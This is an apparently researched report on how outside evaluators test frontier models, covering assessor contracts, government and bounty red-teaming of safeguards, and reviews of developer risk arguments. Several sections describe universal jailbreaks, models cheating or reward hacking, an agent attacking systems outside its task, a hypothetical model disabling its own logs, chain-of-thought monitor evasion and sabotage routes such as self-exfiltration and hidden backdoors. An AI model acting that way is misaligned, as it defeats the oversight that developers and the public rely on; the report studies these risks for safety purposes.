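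METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025 took only 15 days from first access to published report. OpenAI gave METR an early checkpoint on November 4 and a version with visible reasoning a day later. METR sent OpenAI a list of questions that testing alone couldn't answer, such as whether the model's training might have taught it to hide information. OpenAI provided a second checkpoint on November 7 and answered the most important questions on November 10. On November 12 OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the second checkpoint, by then the final one, and said that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed it, and METR published it on November 19.

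OpenAI retained the right to store what METR typed into the model version with visible reasoning. Assessors often face this problem, because a test is less useful once the developer has a copy of the questions. OpenAI offers "zero data retention", under which it keeps nothing, but only where technically feasible. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and described the sample as limited.

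### What the clauses cover

The published clauses seem to come from at least two kinds of agreement, since one calls the assessor a "Supplier" and another refers to a "Researcher". OpenAI does not say which assessors signed which kind. The differences between the agreements matter most for old findings and for findings about models already on sale.

| | "Supplier" wording | "Researcher" wording |
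|---|---|---|
| Results from a version the public cannot use | Confidential; publication needs OpenAI's written approval | The same, until the time limit |
| Results from the public version | Approval needed if the results come from work under the contract | Free to appear in non-commercial research |
| Time limit | None in the published clauses | Two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets |
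| Disclosure that a law or court requires | No exception in the published clauses | Allowed, but the assessor must try to limit it and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding |

The Supplier wording makes confidential anything the assessor learns about OpenAI's business or technology through the work, everything she produces, and the terms of the contract. She may still use her results for non-commercial research and teaching, provided she discloses nothing confidential without permission and gets OpenAI's written approval before publication.

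The definition of a "Non-Public Model" includes any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the assessor's proposed publication date. A model's launch therefore lifts the publication restrictions only on results from the released version. Early checkpoints and helpful-only versions, which often give assessors their most revealing results, stay non-public, perhaps permanently.

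### A disputed flaw, step by step

Suppose OpenAI gives an assessor a model in March 2026 and plans to release it on April 1. On March 10 she finds that the model, when told to maintain a company's servers, sometimes switches off the logs that record its actions. She thinks the release should wait. OpenAI replies that her test is unrealistic and goes ahead with the release.

Until April 1, the assessor can argue her case only with OpenAI. The published clauses do not let her warn a journalist, a future customer or another evaluator. She also cannot volunteer the finding to a regulator, because even the Researcher wording exempts only disclosures that the law compels. If she went to the authorities anyway, a whistleblower law might protect her, depending on where she works and whether the law covers contractors. Under the Supplier wording, she also could not say publicly which clause prevented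 her from speaking.

OpenAI writes the system card. It told the Future of Life Institute that it shows assessors any summary of their findings before release, but has "the final say" over what goes into the card. If a summary plays down a flaw, the assessor who found it can object but can't correct the summary publicly.

After the release, she can ask for permission to publish her March results. She can also open an ordinary account and repeat the test on the public model. OpenAI told the institute that evaluators who do this independently may publish without the company's approval. If the model still switches off its logs, she can publish that finding, although she still can't reveal that OpenAI knew in March. If OpenAI has fixed the flaw without announcing it, her new test won't find it, and customers never learn that it existed. An ordinary account also won't help if the evidence was in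 the model's unedited chain of thought or in a helpful-only version, because customers don't have access to either.

In March 2028 the Researcher wording would no longer keep her original results confidential, unless they contained a trade secret, such as details of how OpenAI trains or monitors its models. The clause doesn't specify who decides what is a trade secret. The two years run from the "disclosure" of information, a date that is clear for a document OpenAI handed over but less clear for a flaw she found herself. Under the Supplier wording, she would still need to ask OpenAI for permission. In either case her results would be out of date. Only 14 months separated o3 from GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model could be replaced more than once in two years.

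### Whether OpenAI has used approval to suppress bad news

OpenAI says it reviews assessors' reports to protect confidential information and to check that the reports are factually accurate. The first reason is strong, because a developer that couldn't rely on confidentiality would share less, leaving assessors with less evidence for judging its models. METR, which has no obvious interest in defending the clause, calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property.

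Checking accuracy is a weaker reason for review than protecting confidential information. OpenAI's lawyers can identify a trade secret without judging the finding, but nobody can check the accuracy of "this model is unsafe to release" without deciding whether they agree. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review its reports only for confidential material, but such an understanding does not bind OpenAI, and there is no public evidence that other assessors have one. Communications staff are also involved in the review, which is awkward because part of their job is to protect the company's reputation.

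OpenAI has restricted published reports less than these terms might suggest. In June 2026 it approved METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, despite the report's findings of cheating and concealment. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, and it says the same about its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After readers asked about the GPT-5 report, Lucas Sato of METR listed what had been removed: details of METR's questions to OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report.

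This is good evidence that OpenAI lets assessors publish embarrassing findings, but none of these reports told it to hold back a finished model, so they don't show what it would do if approving a report meant losing a launch. METR also has unusually strong leverage because it takes no fee, it is well known, and OpenAI would attract attention if METR stopped working with it. A small company that depends on OpenAI's payments has much less leverage, and if OpenAI had blocked its report, the contract would prevent the company from saying so. OpenAI could settle much of the doubt by publishing how many reports it has refused or asked assessors to change.

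Confidentiality can also leave readers with only part of the argument for a conclusion, even when nobody suppresses anything. METR concluded that OpenAI's models were unlikely to become dangerous in certain ways within six months of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, partly because it expected their time horizon to stay below 20 hours. METR was more confident in that ceiling because of information from OpenAI that it could not publish.

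### Terms at Anthropic, Google and Meta

No comparable contract text from Anthropic, Google or Meta seems to have been public before October 2026. By then, attention had turned to the terms for embedded evaluators. OpenAI's clauses look restrictive partly because outsiders cannot compare them with the other companies' terms.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) records that OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered the institute's questions in the summer of 2025, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. Anthropic did respond to the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) later that year, and when asked who had tested its model, it referred the institute to its system cards and transparency web page. Anthropic's publication of Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 is more informative, because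 a strict contract would have let Anthropic hide that finding. But it doesn't show whether Apollo could have published the advice if Anthropic had objected.

Google has kept more discretion over whether to use outside evaluators. In a filing with the OECD, it wrote that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a dangerous capability. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes a letter in which the lawmakers complained that the company's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations". They also objected that Google would not confirm whether bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. Meta's list of the organisations that tested Muse Spark does not include what they were free to say.

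Generous terms can be just as hard to assess. In the 2025 survey, Zhipu ticked options saying that evaluators could publish without its approval and that it would reproduce an independent report without redactions. OpenAI ticked the publication option only for tests of its released models, and did not tick the one on redactions. But Zhipu also wrote that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with evaluators, and it declined to name them, so outsiders could not ask them whether it had kept its promise.

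### OpenAI's guidance for evaluators

In May 2026 OpenAI moved from setting the terms of publication to advising evaluators on how to test and what to report. Its advice focuses on the scaffold, which OpenAI calls a harness, because a model that uses tools over many steps can succeed with one harness and fail with another. For example, GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of a long task.

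OpenAI recommends a different set-up for each kind of claim. To measure the most a model can do, evaluators should use the best harness and a realistic budget, and should call the score a lower bound if performance is still rising when the budget runs out. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should copy the strongest attack a realistic adversary could carry out. The UK AI Security Institute did this with GPT-5.5. Its experts found a jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied it automatically.

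Under the guidance, evaluators should also check whether a score accurately reflects what the model can do. A model may have seen the answers in training, refused some questions, or failed because a task was impossible. It may also have cheated or sandbagged. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after removing successes that came from reward hacking.

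This advice helps evaluators, especially as OpenAI says it also gives them specific instructions for getting the best performance from its models, which few outsiders could work out in three weeks. It also helps OpenAI, which hopes to influence national and international standards. Its criteria would give it credible grounds for disputing an unwelcome result, for instance by arguing that an attacker had an unrealistically large budget. But the advice can also work against OpenAI, because better harnesses make a model look more dangerous as well as more capable, which can oblige the company to add safeguards.

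OpenAI's recommendation that evaluators run at least a baseline of its models in Codex deserves more suspicion. OpenAI's reason is that customers are likely to use Codex, but the recommendation also makes an OpenAI product part of the standard test. The baseline may also be low for some purposes. When METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, it estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold. The two sets of tasks were not identical, and METR suspected that Codex suited a different kind of work, but an evaluator who ran only the baseline could still have badly underestimated the model.

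Governments have started to write their own guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, has issued a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators should by default be as transparent as possible and let others replicate their work where feasible. Assessors under OpenAI's contract can follow that advice only to the extent that OpenAI approves.

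OpenAI's list of what a report should disclose includes the claim, the tasks, the model version, the harness, the budget and the checks for cheating. It omits who paid the assessor, whether the developer had to approve the report, and what the developer removed. METR still puts a note about OpenAI's approval at the top of its reports.

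## Government institutes and paid bug hunters

Outside testers' influence is easier to see in tests of safeguards than in tests of what a model can do, because the developer can often repair a broken safeguard within days and ask the tester to try again. On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what two government institutes, the American CAISI and the British AISI, had found in their defences. Anthropic had also tried bug hunters, who compete for a prize and usually get nothing unless they find a flaw.

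### ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, studied how it worked and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in.

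CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. After further work, it found an attack that bypassed those protections and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says that CAISI reported the attack immediately and that the flaws were fixed within one business day. It doesn't say whether anyone else had exploited them before then.

This is stronger evidence of an outsider's influence than Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4, because the developer didn't already know about these flaws and fixed them after receiving the report. Anthropic said it already knew about the problem Apollo raised.

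AISI instead tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, starting in May 2025 and continuing through the products' release in July and August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that work on many forbidden requests. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal rules on biological misuse and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off some protections, including account bans, so that AISI could examine one component at a time.

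AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again, with meetings roughly every week. This work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the flaws had let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and further trained its classifiers, the programs that read conversations and flag dangerous content. OpenAI did not rank the flaws by severity or say how long the repairs took.

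FAR.AI, a private assessor, spent less time on ChatGPT Agent and found less. VentureBeat reports that it found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours. It also criticised the design for relying heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. Repairing individual vulnerabilities would not address that criticism if the repaired parts all still depended on the same monitor.

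### The institutes and Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic defends against misuse with filters called Constitutional Classifiers. The company writes a list of principles for what content to allow and what to forbid. For example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. Claude then generates many example requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden. Anthropic uses these examples to train one classifier that checks what users send and another that checks what the model writes back.

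Both institutes attacked several versions of these classifiers, including the ones for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic gave them models with every level of protection, from none to the full set. They also had documents on the design, a list of known weaknesses and the exact requests the classifiers were supposed to block. They could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew how close an attempt had come to succeeding.

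Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists five kinds of finding, several of them universal jailbreaks. Anthropic says it patched some weaknesses and improved its filters against others. After one universal jailbreak, it concluded that blocking that attack alone would leave similar ones open, so it "fundamentally restructure[d]" its safeguard architecture. The institutes also built an automated system that produced an effective universal jailbreak, and Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published the account.

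A redesign is a bigger change than a patch, but outsiders have little way to check this one. Anthropic didn't describe the new architecture, say how many flaws there were or give any repair times. NIST, which houses CAISI, confirmed that CAISI's work had led to "concrete security improvements" at both companies, and AISI welcomed the two companies' accounts. Both statements support the general account, but the agencies referred readers to the companies' posts for the specifics.

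### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic and HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties, ran two contests to break the classifiers before they went into Anthropic's products. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and the research paper behind it, which has the same title and year.

| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339 |
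| Length | Two months | Seven days in February 2025 |
| Estimated effort | About 4,720 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Task | Ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One, and another on the borderline |

Anthropic picked the 405 from 800 applicants based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Its rough estimate of the hours they spent is based on surveys that paid $50 per response, and has a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

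None of the 183 people broke the system in that time, which is impressive, but the system was a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 machine-generated attacks. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The new version needed 23.7% more computing power than an unprotected model and refused 0.38% more harmless requests, which was not a statistically significant difference.

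In the public challenge, a system using the same technique withstood attacks for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid $55,000 because it also rewarded two winners who had not qualified for the original prizes.

Public participants had some advantages that real attackers lack. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also didn't change the classifiers during the week or act against users who repeatedly triggered them, both of which it could do in a real product. The result doesn't show that the classifiers would have failed within a week of a real launch.

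The effect of the contests is less clear. Anthropic promised to use the findings in later versions but named no specific fix. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says the winners' methods strengthened Claude's protections, but HackerOne sells such contests and gives no example of a change. There is better evidence that the institutes affected Anthropic's safeguards, because Anthropic links one of their jailbreaks to the redesign.

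### What each kind of tester is rewarded for

A bug hunter has a strong reason to find whatever wins the prize and little reason to look for anything else. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal of the bounty. He thought that a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. A hunter who got nine of the ten answers would have found something dangerous and still missed the top prize. (The bounty paid out more than its survey fees, so lesser results apparently earned something.)

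There is a reasonable case for the narrower goal. In its work on biological misuse, OpenAI argues that a single bad answer matters less because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. That argument is stronger for growing a pathogen than for a task where one missing fact is the main obstacle. In either case, the developer decides what counts as a flaw. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's tests of newer classifiers, counts an attack as successful if the answer earns at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer. A higher threshold would make the same classifiers look safer.

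Prizes also let a developer buy a lot of work cheaply. The public challenge paid out $55,000, about $15 per hour of effort, and 335 of the 339 participants received nothing. OpenAI's GPT-4 testers typically earned several times that rate, regardless of what they found. But bug hunters can stop whenever the odds look poor, and nobody pays them to document what they tried. If nobody claims a prize, the safeguard may be strong or the prize may be too small. Anthropic announced the challenge prizes on the third day and the winners succeeded on the sixth and seventh, so the money may have helped, though the winners had also had more practice by then.

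Government testers are paid a salary whether or not they find a flaw. They can spend months learning a system, and they lose no fee if they tell a developer that its whole design is wrong. But they need the developer to keep giving them access. AISI describes its purpose as informing governments about AI's risks and helping developers improve their security, and the second aim especially depends on good relations with the companies. Nothing in either company's account suggests that an institute has lost access because of its findings.

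Anthropic considers the two approaches complementary, with bounties producing many varied reports and specialist teams finding subtler flaws. Its experience fits that description, but the institutes also had internal documents and classifier scores. Some bug hunters might have found the same flaws with the same information.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

The institutes' published tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra in 2026 dealt more with the models' capabilities than with safeguards against misuse. AISI found that Mythos Preview continued to improve at short hacking puzzles and became much better at simulated attacks with many steps. A developer can restrict a model in response to such results but can't patch a capability as it would a flaw. There seems to be no public evidence that the tests changed how Anthropic released Mythos Preview.

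AISI tested both the capabilities and the safeguards of GPT-5.5. The model was the second to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. AISI also found the cyber jailbreak mentioned earlier, about a year after it began helping OpenAI strengthen its biological safeguards. The jailbreak suggests that success with one set of safeguards doesn't automatically carry over to another, though it doesn't show that the biological repairs failed, since cyber safeguards are separate.

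AISI tested whether Astra would stay within the limits of its task. Agents in the institute's own cyber tests had acted against real organisations that July, but everything in this test was simulated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked external software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much that affected its behaviour.

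OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, says Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But on September 28 AISI reported that Astra made such attacks more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. Both could be accurate because OpenAI and AISI tested different situations. However, OpenAI had AISI's results before the launch and still released Astra.

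AISI also examined whether Astra could evade the monitor that reads its chain of thought, which is one of OpenAI's safeguards against the model acting on its own. Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing. AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and it ran out of time for tests in which the model works as an agent.

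OpenAI's customers see summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks, so anyone who relies on them to monitor the model would miss a great deal. OpenAI could repair this problem, but it published the finding without saying whether it had done so.

OpenAI restricted Astra, at first allowing only a group of testers to use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI links its stricter controls to its own judgement that the model had reached the "Critical" level and to an attack by its agents on the company Hugging Face in July. It does not credit AISI's tests, so there is no public evidence that they changed the release.

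This testing is still voluntary, although more developers now agree to it. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before public release, according to Machine Herald's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026), an AI-written news article. On the same day, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. Anthropic lists its work with both institutes under its voluntary commitments.

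### Are the safeguards harder to defeat?

A fix that stops one attack may not stop the next, as OpenAI's testing of Astra illustrates. The company retried known jailbreaks and found that the safeguards had not become materially weaker against them. But when it searched for new methods, it found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it had to add further protections.

The number of flaws repaired is also hard to interpret without knowing how many remain. One way to estimate the total is to have two teams attack the same safeguards separately and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10. If 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 15 (12 × 10 ÷ 8), so the teams have probably found most of them. If only 1 appears on both, the estimate is 120. Both estimates are probably too low, since some flaws are harder for everyone to find.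 Both institutes attacked Anthropic's classifiers, but Anthropic reported their findings together, so outsiders can't compare them.

The effort needed to break each new version is better evidence of improvement than a count of repairs. OpenAI reports that AISI thought the biological safeguards became substantially stronger during the 2025 work. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished. However, OpenAI had spent months strengthening the safeguards against this team's attacks, and a new team with different methods might have found them easier to break.

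The most convincing test would be to give skilled newcomers the same access and prize for each version, and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. Testers would also need to check that the new version still answers harmless questions, since a model that refuses everything is very hard to jailbreak. Anthropic has started to collect some of the data this needs. In the tests described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, participants report how long each jailbreak took to develop. Anthropic also counts their queries, leaving out users whose requests the classifiers rarely block, because they may have joined for free use of the model.

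Astra's results show why the test conditions matter. On a fixed set of hostile prompts about high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. But OpenAI had generated the prompts with attacker models instructed to defeat its GPT models, and it says it expected the earlier GPT models to do badly. It also tested the models without the classifiers that protect them in use.

Results from outside testing were more modest. SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99% to 95.3%, so some of the gain may come from greater general caution. Four private firms attacked Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The firms could see which stage of the defences had blocked them, which makes their failure more informative.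 But the criteria counted only jailbreaks that left the model able to do the forbidden task well, so the result doesn't rule out weaker ones.

Attackers' tools are improving too. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A program might need much less time to defeat a safeguard that would occupy a skilled person for weeks, so developers would have to measure the effort required again as the tools get better.

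## Outside review of a developer's own risk argument

A developer's decision to release a model depends partly on an argument about which dangers matter, how good the evidence is on each and how much risk remains. Methodology reviewers look for mistakes in that argument, while red-teamers attack safeguards to see whether they break. The records of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss in 2025 and of the risk reports Anthropic began publishing that autumn are detailed enough to compare the reviewers' advice with what each developer did next.

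### The gpt-oss experiment

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025 and cannot take them back. Before the release, its researchers imitated an attacker by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and let the model browse the web during training. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles. They wanted to know whether even this version would stay below "High", the level under "Critical" in OpenAI's safety policy.

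Few outsiders could have repeated this test at full scale, and OpenAI thought a smaller one would reveal little about the worst case. That is a good reason to ask for a review instead, since the failure of a weak attack is little evidence that a stronger one would fail. But with only a review, OpenAI remained the only source of the results.

METR (2025) received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of tests, and then joined other outside reviewers in meeting the researchers. The early results came from o4-mini. OpenAI ran the experiment on gpt-oss-120b after receiving the reviewers' advice, so METR mostly reviewed a plan, although it later checked the published paper too.

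OpenAI would consider only recommendations from the review that related to catastrophic risk, improved the training or the tests, and took no more than 14 business days to carry out. It did not ask METR whether to release the weights. METR also did not consider better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes the new weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The table gives METR's own count of what OpenAI adopted.

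| Subject of the recommendation | Made | Adopted | Urgent ones adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full ability | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Further tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | None made |
| Information METR asked for | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |

By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the six urgent recommendations and three of the other 11, for a total of eight. OpenAI counted nine, and the difference may be an urgent recommendation that METR considers only partly met. OpenAI told METR why it refused the rest.

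One of the urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3, already close to the "High" level, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a model's score on that test could matter a great deal. METR asked for checks on the benchmark, an earlier version of which had overstated performance. OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. METR also wanted the model to train on material more like ProtocolQA, so OpenAI added laboratory protocols in which o3 had deliberately inserted mistakes. The correction removed inflated scores and the extra training was meant to raise them, so METR's requests served to improve the measurement, not to favor a particular result.

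METR had less success when it asked what result would have counted as "High". OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Readers therefore can't judge how close the model came to the "High" threshold, although they can judge how hard OpenAI pushed the model.

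OpenAI reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in either field, and the company released the model. The reviewers improved the experiment, but there is no public sign that they changed the decision.

### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

Anthropic gave METR a whole risk argument to review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument as practice for reports that the company's policy might later require. The report assesses how likely Claude Opus 4 or 4.1, acting on its own, is to do something that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe.

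The argument has two layers, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out. Anthropic listed nine ways in which sabotage could prepare the ground for a catastrophe. A model might do deliberately poor work on safety research, for example, or hide back doors in code, corrupt the training data of its successors, or copy itself out of the company. Anthropic then named the obstacles to each. Underneath were three general claims about Opus 4:

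- It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

From these, Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

The review began on August 20, 2025, and ended with a version of the report dated October 26. METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, data samples from the company's alignment tests, and the company's internal evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. METR could also talk to Apollo about the early Opus 4 snapshot.

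METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. Several concerned training pressure on the chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that it might not have been. Anthropic revised parts of the report and later discussed the problem publicly in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence of a reviewer's influence, because the discovery came after METR's question and affected one of the three main claims.

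METR's main remaining disagreement was with Anthropic's argument that a model with a secret motive would have to plan its deception, and that the planning would appear in its written reasoning. METR replied that hiding a motive might need no planning, because training could make it automatic. A model might learn to recognise tests in the same way, and then its good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests would be weaker evidence of alignment. METR still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

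An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor ones. Some of the published issues were not in the draft, so METR withdrew more of its original complaints than the difference between the totals.

### The 2026 reports: agreement without adequate evidence

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to show that its models could not do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold but admitted that the judgement was more subjective than it would like, so it still wrote a sabotage report for the model, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5.

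In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it criticised the evidence more sharply. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, and METR marked its view of that claim as "uncertain". METR expected the model to recognise artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often that happened or what difference it made. METR had also seen Opus 4.6 cheat on METR's tasks in 19 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

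Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic wrote that none of them thought better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the system card, three had at first said that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question the first time. METR pointed out that they may also have felt pressure to change their minds, and it couldn't tell from Anthropic's description which had happened.

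A survey was again a weak point in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which covered several kinds of danger. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and development and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to support a conclusion about overall risk. It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, long before it fully automated the work. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

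Another reason METR agreed with the sabotage report was that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model. If a later model is dangerous, finding out through weeks of public use could cause serious harm, and the quality of the argument before release will matter more than whether its conclusion turns out to be right.

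Anthropic revised both documents. METR sent its draft review of the sabotage report on February 25, 2026, received a revised report on March 3, and then withdrew two significant and six minor criticisms. One was that Anthropic had looked for the origins of misalignment mainly in reinforcement learning, although earlier stages of training could also produce it. METR also wrote a second review of the section on automated research, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drops the criticism about the missing answer, but still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

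Some advice did not carry over from one report to the next. In October 2025 METR suggested testing whether models could tell an evaluation from real use, and in March 2026 it was still asking Anthropic to investigate this evaluation awareness. The pilot report also stated that its conclusions held only if no other major AI developer used Claude on a large scale, because another company might have weaker safeguards against sabotage. The Opus 4.6 report omitted this condition and METR asked Anthropic to restore it, but the March 3 version still lacked it. METR also recommended extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%.

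In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR had argued for months that the evidence on misalignment was weaker than Anthropic claimed. But Anthropic had more capable models by then, and nothing public seems to link the new rating to METR's reviews.

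METR does not have the expertise to review every chapter of these reports. SecureBio carried out a pilot review of the material on chemical and biological weapons. It describes an arrangement in which the reviewer sees all the non-public data behind the developer's judgement, asks follow-up questions and then publishes conclusions about the risk. That access matters particularly in biology, where Anthropic relies heavily on the opinions of a few experts. A reader who sees only a summary can't tell whether the experts disagreed or how they reached their scores.

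### When Anthropic's policy requires a review

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3 introduced regular Risk Reports and a section on external review. The details below come from version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026.

Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if two conditions hold. First, the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one whose contribution has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. Second, the public version is significantly redacted, meaning it omits so much that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. It has less control over the second condition, because the Long-Term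 Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a say over who sits on the company's board, can also declare a report significantly redacted. At least 200 employees see the full version and can object.

Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was below its older threshold for AI research, and it does not seem to have announced that any later model has crossed the new one. The reviews so far therefore appear to have been voluntary. A model could be much more dangerous than Opus 4.6 without a review being compulsory, although since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, in public or in private.

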